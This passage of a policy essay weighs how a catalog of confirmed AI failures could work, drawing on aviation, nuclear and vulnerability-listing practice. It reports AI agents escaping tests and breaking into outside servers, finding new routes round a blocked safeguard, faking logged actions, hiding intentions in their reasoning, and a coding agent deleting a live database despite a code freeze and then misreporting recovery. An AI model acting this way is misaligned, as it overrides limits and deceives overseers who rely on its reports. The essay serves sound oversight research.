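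Aviation deals with this risk by agreeing on the rules beforehand. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a report that the program accepts protects the employee from both the employer and the FAA. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* explains that pilots have historically worried more about the FAA and flight attendants more about their employers. A written memorandum of understanding sets the terms, and committees review the reports. The *ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) from ACSF, an industry safety group, credits the lack of punishment with making crews more willing to describe their own errors.

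An AI version could specify which staff may talk to an evaluator, what information they must remove first, and who decides whether they broke the rules. It would protect a researcher who followed those rules while leaving the company free to discipline someone who leaked model weights. If such an agreement had covered METR's inquiry, Korbak and OpenAI would at least have had a common standard for their dispute.

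### When an entry brings a duty to repair

A developer has less incentive to report a failure if a catalog entry obliges it to make an expensive repair. The company with a disclosure cost of $20 million and a concealment penalty of $50 million reports if the chance of discovery exceeds 29 percent. If a listing also cost it $100 million that it would otherwise have avoided, perhaps because it had to withdraw a model for several weeks, disclosure would cost $120 million and concealment that was discovered would cost $170 million. The company would then report only if the chance of discovery exceeded 71 percent.

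The KEV catalog largely avoids this problem because the people who supply the evidence usually don't have to make the repairs. ASRS avoids it because it has no power to order anything. Drug companies and carmakers do report on products they may have to fix, but they face penalties for not reporting, and doctors, police and customers can report the same events. Frontier developers would often be both the main source of evidence and responsible for the repairs.

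Regulators could reward a developer that reports its own failure, for instance with a longer deadline for the repair. If self-reporting cut the repair cost in this example from $100 million to $50 million, the threshold would fall from 71 to 41 percent. But the public would wait longer for the repair, so a longer deadline makes more sense for a near miss than for a failure that is already hurting people.

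An entry for a failure mode could also bind every developer whose models share the fault. A company that had already fixed the problem might then want it listed, because its rivals would have to spend money fixing it too. A developer has no such motive when only its own models have the fault, so the catalog would then have to rely more on penalties and on reports from employees and victims.

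## What does it take to confirm an AI failure?

Victims and employees who report a failure can be wrong, and a developer may leave out embarrassing details, so someone has to check a report before it becomes a catalog entry with legal consequences. A sentence like "an AI agent broke into our server" contains several claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
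|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Server records, damaged files, the false message itself | The victim |
| An AI system did it | Network addresses, accounts and credentials that match a developer's logs | The victim and the developer, each with a part |
| Nobody told the system to do it | Its full instructions and everything it read | The company running it |
| A named cause explains it | Training records, code, repeated tests | The developer |

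It is harder to confirm whose AI system caused an incident than to confirm that an AI system was responsible, and harder still to explain how the system came to behave that way. Hugging Face could tell from its own records that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it needed evidence from OpenAI to learn whose system it was. Even METR's six days on site did not establish how training had produced the behavior.

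A catalog entry should require proof that the event happened and that an identified AI system caused it, since otherwise nobody knows whose product needs repair. It should not require proof that the system acted without instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA do not count an action as a control incident if it was caused by a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the AI reads) or a deliberately planted backdoor, but a customer whose agent follows instructions in a stranger's email still has a faulty product. The entry should record where the instructions came from, because that affects who can fix the problem.

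An entry doesn't need a proven cause either. CISA lists a software flaw when there is evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, regardless of how the flaw got into the code. Similarly, a company can take away an agent's power to delete live data before anyone knows why the agent deleted it. To record causes, a catalog could copy a labeling scheme that the AI Incident Database hosts. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the scheme marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

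### Why software flaws are easier to confirm

A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw can often send the vendor a short program that triggers it every time. This is much harder with AI, partly because people expect AI models to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. One unwanted email that gets through is almost no evidence of a flaw, and even thousands may not matter much, but a repeatable way of getting past the filter does. Developers consider some other errors unacceptable even once. Deleting a customer's live database is probably one of them, so a single well-documented case should be enough for a catalog entry, while a claim that a hiring tool is biased needs statistics.

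The product can also change before anyone checks the report. Most commercial models run on the developer's servers, where users can't see which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders can no longer reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. A developer can even withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Secrecy also makes AI failures hard to confirm. Outsiders can inspect the faulty part of publicly available software, as Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues note in *Mind the Gap*, but companies usually keep their AI models and data confidential. This makes it hard to share or reproduce a weakness without revealing something the owner wants to protect. As of June 2025, only three of the nine collections they compared contained incidents that someone else could reproduce. The AI Incident Database and the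 OECD's monitor were not among the three.

An agent's behavior also depends on its surroundings. A customer-service agent might give good advice when it can look up a customer's past orders, and poor advice when the lookup service is overloaded and doesn't respond. An investigator who tested the agent while the service was working would find nothing wrong.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

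Suppose that an agent deletes a database in one session out of 10,000, and that sessions are independent. The chance of getting through n sessions without a deletion is 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of seeing at least one deletion = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| Test sessions | Chance of at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

If a failure occurs in about 1 in 10,000 sessions, an investigator needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If each session cost $2, the test would cost $60,000.

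A test that produces no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. After n sessions without a failure, an investigator can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30,000 sessions, the limit is about 1 in 10,000, because an agent that fails that often would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through all of them without a failure. At that rate, a service that handles a million sessions a day could still delete about 100 databases a day.

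Proving a repair is even harder. If a developer claimed to have cut the failure rate tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, an investigator would need about 300,000 sessions without a failure to confirm it. An agent that failed at exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, so the repair would have to be considerably better than claimed to pass reliably.

Good records can greatly reduce this work. Suppose the agent deletes a database only when two databases have nearly identical names. This happens in one session out of 5,000, and the agent deletes a database in half of those sessions, so its overall failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. Someone testing ordinary sessions would need 30,000 of them, but someone with the logs of the original accident could recreate the confusing names and have a 97 percent chance of seeing the failure within five sessions.

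A catalog shouldn't require failures to be reproduced, because that would exclude rare failures and any failure of a model that no longer exists. NHTSA, for example, can confirm that a car crash happened without reproducing it. Repeated tests are more useful for finding a failure's cause or checking whether the current version of the model still has the fault.

### What an investigator needs to know

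Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from aviation, in which investigators trace an accident back from one person's mistake to the practices of the whole organization. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** are the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
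- **Contextual factors** vary with the job. They include a vague task, a tool with too much access, or a web page containing hostile instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes visible flaws in what the agent does and doesn't assume that it has a humanlike mind.

One accident can involve all three. In the case Antipov described, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, which is an error of understanding. The agent must also have had permission to destroy live data, a contextual factor that a customer can change. If the scaffolding ran the command without human approval, the maker of the coding tool could add a confirmation step. An investigator who blamed only the model's mistake would miss these two repairs, which are probably quicker than retraining.

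Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, an email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how little outsiders can learn about a failure without internal records. Public advisories describe the attack, but not whether Copilot misidentified the hidden commands as its user's or correctly identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. The two errors might need different fixes, so without the records outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

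The paper lists three kinds of records that an investigator needs:

- Activity logs, which contain the instructions, everything the model read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with timestamps. The scaffolding needs its own log, since a fault there can look like a fault in the model.
- System documentation, including a record of what changed in each version.
- Information about tools, such as what each one let the agent do, how the agent got access, and what state the tool was in before and after.

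They would include the exact model and system version in every incident report, which none of the three state laws specifically requires. Sensitive logs could stay with the company unless an investigator asked for them. For a severe incident, investigators might also need direct access to the model.

Even complete logs can be misleading. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that training a model not to write down bad intentions can teach it to hide them. Some of OpenAI's agents also faked recorded actions. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's log with records the agent couldn't alter, such as the victim's.

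They also need the company's internal records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving records of who approved a system and how staff reported concerns to their superiors. At OpenAI, the agents' transcripts would not have shown why staff let the test continue after the June security alert.

### How long to keep the logs

Evidence of an AI failure can be deleted before anyone knows it matters. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its internal records, so the evidence could have been lost if it had kept those records for only 30 days.

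Keeping every record for years would create a huge store of private conversations that thieves or a court could obtain. Removing names helps only partly, because other details can still identify people. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep records for a limited default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage for riskier work, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. That seems a sensible compromise, but if the default is 30 days and a victim takes six weeks to complain, the records will already have been deleted.

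### Tracing an agent to its operator

A person harmed by an agent's actions often has no relationship with the company running it. The victim may see only a network address and an account name, and both can belong to someone else if the agent used stolen credentials. A message signed "Claude" doesn't prove that Claude wrote it, since anyone can type the name.

To trace the agent, an investigator has to find out who controlled the address or account, which company's agent was using it at the time, and which model the agent ran on. The logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend would help, because they include session and model identifiers and record whether the agent gained access with its user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation ID to a complaint so that staff can find the right log, but a police department that receives a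 false tip from an agent has no conversation ID.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to open reporting channels for outsiders affected by an agent. A victim who doesn't know which developer to contact would still have to try them all. An official body could instead send the time, address and credentials to every frontier developer and require each to search its logs. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection in much the same way, but only after OpenAI had become suspicious. This method wouldn't work for a downloaded model running on a criminal's own computer.

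### Who could confirm a failure?

A database editor can work quickly and cheaply but sees only what others have published. Even the Agent Incident Registry's quotation rule shows only that a source made a claim.

Developers have the best evidence about their models' failures, but also the strongest reason to interpret it in their own favor. Ezell and colleagues note that developers' internal analysis is mostly unpublished, follows no common standard and isn't checked by outsiders. Catalog maintainers can still accept a developer's admission that its model entered someone's server, much as CISA accepts vendors' security advisories, but they need to check a developer's denial or its claim that the model made an innocent mistake.

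A government institute could compare cases across developers and compel companies to produce evidence. But it may lack people who can interpret the evidence, and confidentiality rules could prevent it from publishing much. Outside evaluators such as METR have more technical skill, but they currently work on terms they negotiate with the companies they assess.

An official body could therefore accept a developer's admission as proof that the event happened, and use its legal powers to give independent evaluators access when the cause or the agent's instructions are disputed.

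### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR's access to Anthropic improved considerably in the fall of 2026, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company gave six METR employees workspace and equipment. They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions.

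Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals and describe which important evidence was missing. A similar report on an incident might be enough to confirm it for an official who could see the full version, but other readers would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

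*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the announcement, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The social ties matter less when an evaluator is checking whether a server log is genuine than when it is judging how dangerous a model is. Revocable access is the more serious problem, because a company could end it just as an inquiry became uncomfortable.

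OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on November 16. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
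| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | First phase covers that one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment and may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which is the most troubling limit for a catalog. Most of the agents on the Hugging Face attackers' message board ran on such a model, so an assessor on Transluce's terms couldn't have told the public what it found about those agents. The full findings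 do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's account of a hidden failure could therefore stay out of the report, although Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

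NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. Having assessors work inside the company is still an improvement on testing finished products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

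The OpenAI pilots focus on alignment and safeguards. Assessors might discover an incident, but a catalog would need someone whose job was to investigate a particular event and who could follow the evidence beyond an agreed list of models. A September pledge by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, which Gyges quotes, came closer because it gave embedded evaluators the task of reporting incidents.

### Should AI flaws have their own numbers?

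A stable number lets a victim, a developer and a regulator know they are discussing the same problem. The CVE program supplies such numbers for software and has occasionally covered AI, as with EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). But it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a model that treats one group of people unfairly may not qualify.

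Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system, Common Flaws and Exposures. It would cover any unexpected behavior outside a model's intent and scope, which developers would state in a document called an extended model card. Automated checks would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

The panel would guard against both exaggerated reports and wrongful dismissals of valid ones. A person could collect a few shocking decisions by a content-moderation model and present ordinary mistakes as a serious flaw. A company could reject a valid report by claiming that the error rate was within normal limits, citing statistics that nobody else can verify. Developers would also have an incentive to define their models' scope narrowly, so that more failures counted as misuse. The proposal tries to prevent this by including common uses in the scope even if the developer didn't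 foresee them. A catalog of real-world failures would still need a test for harm, because unexpected behavior can be harmless.

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed that outside researchers file standardized flaw reports, with legal protection for those who act in good faith. They also proposed shared infrastructure to send the reports to everyone affected.

Bieringer and colleagues argue that simply applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". CVE entries usually describe a defect in a particular product, while many attacks on AI work against whole classes of models, and it is often unclear who has to fix the weakness. Reporting systems for AI harm, meanwhile, lack details about security. The OECD's reporting format has 29 fields, but none covers who the attacker was or how capable. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent third party to oversee AI security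 reporting.

Their conclusion is too sweeping for AI products with ordinary software faults, such as the Langflow flaw, which CISA handled like any other. Even a prompt injection can get a CVE number and a patch, as EchoLeak did. The argument is much stronger for failures like an agent deleting a database, where there is no attacker and no clear range of affected versions. For those, a catalog could give the failure mode a number and list each model, tool and event in which someone has confirmed it. The number shouldn't depend on a category, because categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification built on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other".

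### False entries and late ones

A false entry can drive away a developer's customers, lead others to pay for a repair they don't need, and mislead lawmakers. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". After several false entries, companies might ignore the true ones. But a late entry leaves people exposed to a failure that someone already knows about. If an agent harms 100 users a day, it will harm about 6,000 more during two months of checking.

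How much proof to demand depends on what the entry does. Suppose that listing a real failure now, rather than after another month of checking, would prevent B dollars of harm, and that listing a false one would cost C. Leaving aside the cost of repairs that turn out to be needed, listing now is worthwhile when:

probability that the failure is real > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose acting on a real failure has a benefit of $4 million. If a mistaken public warning would cost $1 million, a warning is justified when the probability that the failure is real exceeds 20 percent. If the catalog entry instead forced the developer to withdraw its model, and a mistake would cost $100 million, the probability would have to exceed 96 percent. The standards of NHTSA, the FDA and CISA roughly follow this pattern, requiring stronger evidence for actions that would cost more if mistaken.

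A catalog could apply both standards by giving each report a number and provisional status at first, and attaching legal consequences only once the report is confirmed. On July 16, such a catalog could have provisionally listed the Hugging Face breach as a break-in to a company's servers by an autonomous AI system, leaving the developer and cause blank. That entry would have been accurate, and other companies could have checked their own servers while OpenAI's agents were still breaking into new systems.

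## Can a record of past failures warn of worse ones?

A catalog cannot list a disaster that has never happened, even if it lists every failure within a day. If the first AI catastrophe killed thousands of people, the confirmed entry and the repair deadline would both come after the deaths. A clean record can also make people careless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

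The usual reply is that near misses tend to come before disasters, and a catalog can record them. Hoefer argues that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. Abraham and colleagues suggest that milder incidents may precede every serious one. The Hugging Face breach did follow a milder incident. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had found agents probing the company's internal network. But a near miss is a useful warning only if it has something in common with the disaster that follows.

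### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known theory of near misses comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and studied more than 75,000 accident reports. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would also reduce big ones.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) identifies two claims in the theory as people now use it. The first is that minor and major accidents occur in a triangular ratio, with many minor accidents for each major one. The second, which matters more for a warning system, is that minor and major accidents have similar causes.

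Heinrich's ratio is clearly not fixed. Later research found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death in confined spaces. Heinrich's files are lost, and *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) notes that researchers have struggled to replicate his findings. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) add in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* that the reporting systems of Heinrich's day made minor injuries and near misses hard to count.

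The causes often differ as well. According to *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers*, transport played a part in 40.3 percent of fatal injuries but only 4.6 percent of injuries that caused no disability. Preventing every transport accident would cut deaths by 40 percent, but a manager who tracked only the mildest injuries would see little change. Conversely, Anderson and Denkl argued in 2010 that the oil and gas industry had concentrated on minor accidents, which fell significantly, while deaths had stopped falling.

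Minor events can help a regulator identify where worse ones are more likely. In Yorio and Moore's study of nearly 25,000 US mining sites over 12 years, reported injuries and near misses were associated with later fatal events, even after accounting for hours worked. But when severity was measured by days of work lost, the link with deaths was steadily weaker for milder injuries, according to an interview in ISHN's *The safety triangle*. The interview does not settle whether minor injuries and deaths in mines share causes, since a badly run mine may simply have more accidents of every kind.

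The total number of small AI failures is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a large one. A thousand deepfake scams are little help in predicting whether an agent will break out of a test. The June alert at OpenAI was a much better warning because the agents were already doing what they would later do in the attack, and only the remaining barriers kept them from reaching outside systems. People could connect the alert to the risk of such an attack using a catalog of failure modes, but not from a running total.

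### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't assume a ratio. It estimates how close each event came to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method:

1. Plant operators send in the event reports that regulations require, and reviewers screen out about 85 percent of them.
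2. For an event that needs detailed study, an analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant. The model contains the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could damage the core, with a probability for each failure.
3. The analyst marks as failed whatever failed in the real event. The model then gives the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.
4. The analyst adjusts the result for repairs or other recovery actions the crew could have taken.
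5. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event exceeds the program's threshold, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

If equipment was broken for a while but no emergency occurred, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that time. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. If the result is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

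Suppose a relief valve sticks open and coolant escapes. The core is damaged only if operators fail to close a backup valve, which has a 1 in 50 chance, and the emergency cooling also fails, which has a 1 in 20 chance. If the two failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. But a misreading that stops operators from closing the valve might also lead them to shut off the cooling. If it did so half the time, the chance of core damage would be 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 100.

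Something similar happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on September 24, 1977. After a false signal closed a feedwater valve, a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC's event sheet lists the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. Pressure fell while the water level in one part of the system rose. The operators apparently relied on the rising level and wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). The incident had no serious consequences, but the NRC's analysts later estimated the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000.

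Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators again cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors. The President's Commission found that the company and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clearer instructions, including one from a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer 13 months before the accident. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at the company's reactors, and the company hadn't told its customers.

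This is good evidence for a shared catalog of near misses, since the warning existed but didn't reach the people who needed it. It is weaker evidence for the scoring method, because the NRC set up its precursor program only after Three Mile Island and calculated the 1 in 1,000 figure in hindsight.

### Ten near misses a year

Scoring near misses lets a regulator estimate the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened. Suppose that an industry has ten near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster:

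expected disasters per year = 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

That is one expected disaster a century. The chance of no disaster in the first ten years is 0.999 to the 100th power, or about 90 percent. An analyst could therefore learn a lot about the risk from the 100 scored near misses in those years, but very little from the fact that no disaster had occurred.

Counting near misses without scoring the risk of each can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the count by nearly half but the total risk by less than a fifth.

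### Why AI has no such score yet

The estimate of one disaster a century assumes that each near miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster. If the true chance were 1 in 50, ten near misses a year would mean a disaster every five years on average. If it were 1 in 100,000, the average wait would be 10,000 years. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures for an AI agent that breaks out of a test.

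The NRC's analysts know which pumps, valves and generators keep a fault from causing core damage, and they have estimates of how often each one fails. AI has no comparable fault model. Researchers haven't agreed on the steps that lead from an escaped agent to a catastrophe, or on how often safeguards such as monitoring fail. They also lack a single outcome as clearly defined as core damage.

AI systems change too quickly for old failure rates to remain reliable. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, while developers replace or retrain their models within months and customers keep connecting them to new tools. Even a good estimate for one model might not apply to its successor, and the missing denominators described earlier make that first estimate hard to get.

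AI safeguards may also fail together. Unlike a broken valve, an AI agent can look for ways around a safeguard. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet in July, its agents found another within days. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would badly understate the risk from such agents. Bracco and Ivaldi make the related point that, for accidents in general, models based on a simple chain of events suit simple systems but not those in which many factors interact.

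A catalog could still give near misses a rougher score by recording which safeguard stopped each one, how many others remained, and whether they would hold against a more capable model. Gemini entered three companies' systems and, by Google's account, stopped on its own, so there may have been no outside safeguard left. That should rank as more serious than a case where a firewall stopped an agent and two more barriers remained, although neither caused damage. The Amazon Q case would be hard to rank because accounts differ on what prevented the damage. The federal definition of a control near-miss includes no such score.

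### Tracking AI failures like an epidemic

Abraham and colleagues look for changes in a whole series of incidents instead of scoring each one. Health agencies do much the same in an epidemic, when they have to act on late and incomplete case counts. The paper divides the life of a type of incident into six phases:

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents |
| Rare occurrence | A few scattered incidents |
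| Rapid expansion | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents stay at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, with working controls |

A regulator might simply monitor a type of incident while it is rare but send investigators when it is growing rapidly. To identify which phase a type of incident is in, the researchers try to correct for late reports, growing use of AI and media attention. They then use statistical software to search the adjusted series for lasting changes.

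The phases inferred from press reports about self-driving cars matched California's mandatory records barely better than chance, as described earlier. The result for deepfakes was more encouraging. In a series of 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, the raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already shifted to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

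A year's warning would be very valuable, but this result doesn't show that anyone could have had one. The software analyzed the whole series, including the years after the shift, so it wasn't forecasting. The result held up when the team varied its assumptions, but every version relied on the same kind of press reports, and there is no compulsory record of deepfakes to check those reports against.

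Reporting bias can produce the same pattern the method is meant to detect. A type of harm seems to spread when journalists become interested in it and seems to come under control when they lose interest. The researchers used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention, but searches can't fully capture what reporters and database editors choose to record. Reporting delays also limit the method. Reports on self-driving incidents came an average of 170 days after the event.

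Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should declare the phases, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate, they read the self-driving reports and picked three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, a 2022 Cruise crash that marked the company's expansion, and the 2023 dragging case that led to Cruise's exit. These choices are sensible, but this was not a blind test because the same paper analyzes the state's crash records.

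Such declarations can be influential. An AI Incident Database blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported this as the finding of a study. An official catalog would attract even more attention, so it would need to explain how its experts reached each judgment.

None of this helps with a type of failure that has never occurred. According to the paper, the lack of evidence in its first phase does not show that there is no risk.

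### Observed harm or precaution

Lawmakers also disagree about how much evidence they need before they act. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, US Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for keeping to existing rules until we understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others took a milder position in their 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, asking for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

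This caution is reasonable. People can imagine any number of catastrophes, and a rule aimed at the wrong one costs money and may be hard to repeal. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no past data exist for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. The nuclear comparison supports this point, because without a fault model, a precise probability of AI catastrophe is mostly guesswork.

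Casper and colleagues, who collected these statements, reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company worked on the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and the companies that regulation would affect pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose.

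They also compare the calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. This comparison is less persuasive because it relies on a case in which the warnings proved right, and a fair test would also include warnings that proved wrong.

Casper and colleagues are most useful where they distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring documents or reports. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. Incident reporting is one of the 15 process measures they propose. If the reports led to stricter rules later, as critics might fear, lawmakers would be acting on evidence, as those critics had asked.

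There is little disagreement left about reporting itself. The 2024 article also called for it, as did Bommasani and colleagues in the California Report. The harder question is when a report should lead to a binding rule. A catalog involves process rules for reporting and listing failures, as well as a substantive duty to mitigate them.

A catalog would provide confirmed cases for people who want to see harm first. Before 2026, an AI agent breaking into another company during a test might have sounded like speculation, but three leading developers have now confirmed such cases. Detailed entries would also help answer Casado's question about marginal risk, because investigators could compare what the agents did with what an ordinary hacker could have done using existing tools.

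People who favor precaution would benefit from a catalog that included near misses, because it would give lawmakers grounds to act before a catastrophe. A law could set the trigger in advance. For example, it could require every frontier developer to meet a stricter isolation standard if investigators confirmed that agents at two developers had escaped their test environments. The catalog would also make predictions easier to test. Someone who expects AI agents to attack power grids could name the smaller failures that should come first. If none appeared in the catalog after several years of good reporting, that person's case would be weaker.

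Some catastrophes may happen without smaller ones coming first. The first confirmed case of a terrorist using AI to design a virus could be an epidemic. The lack of earlier cases in a catalog would not show that this risk is low, so lawmakers would have to rely on tests of what the models can do and on what biologists know about how such a virus could spread.

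## Could a listing create a binding duty to mitigate?

A law could make a catalog entry binding in at least three ways. The entry could set a repair deadline itself, as a KEV listing does for federal agencies. It could open an inquiry that may end in an order, as a crash report to NHTSA can. Or it could add a test that every later model must pass. No law yet attaches any of these duties to a list of failures in how AI models behave. CISA keeps adding AI products to the KEV catalog, but these entries are for ordinary software flaws. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added more AI infrastructure on September 2.

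Several proposals would create part of a KEV-style list for AI. Bieringer and colleagues come closest to CISA's entry rule, arguing that AI security reporting should record which weaknesses attackers exploit, because researchers already know that almost every model has weaknesses. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes an AI vulnerability database and calls for new severity scores and mitigation strategies. The Record reported that a Senate bill from Mark Warner and a colleague would make NIST adapt the National Vulnerability Database, the government's main list of software flaws, to the ways AI differs from other software. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation described SAFE, a voluntary exchange whose members would have 30 days to publish a preliminary report on an incident, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All four concern recording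 or sharing failures rather than legally enforceable repair deadlines.

### A draft entry for the Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the live database. He then got a message from the agent that a rollback to an earlier state would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

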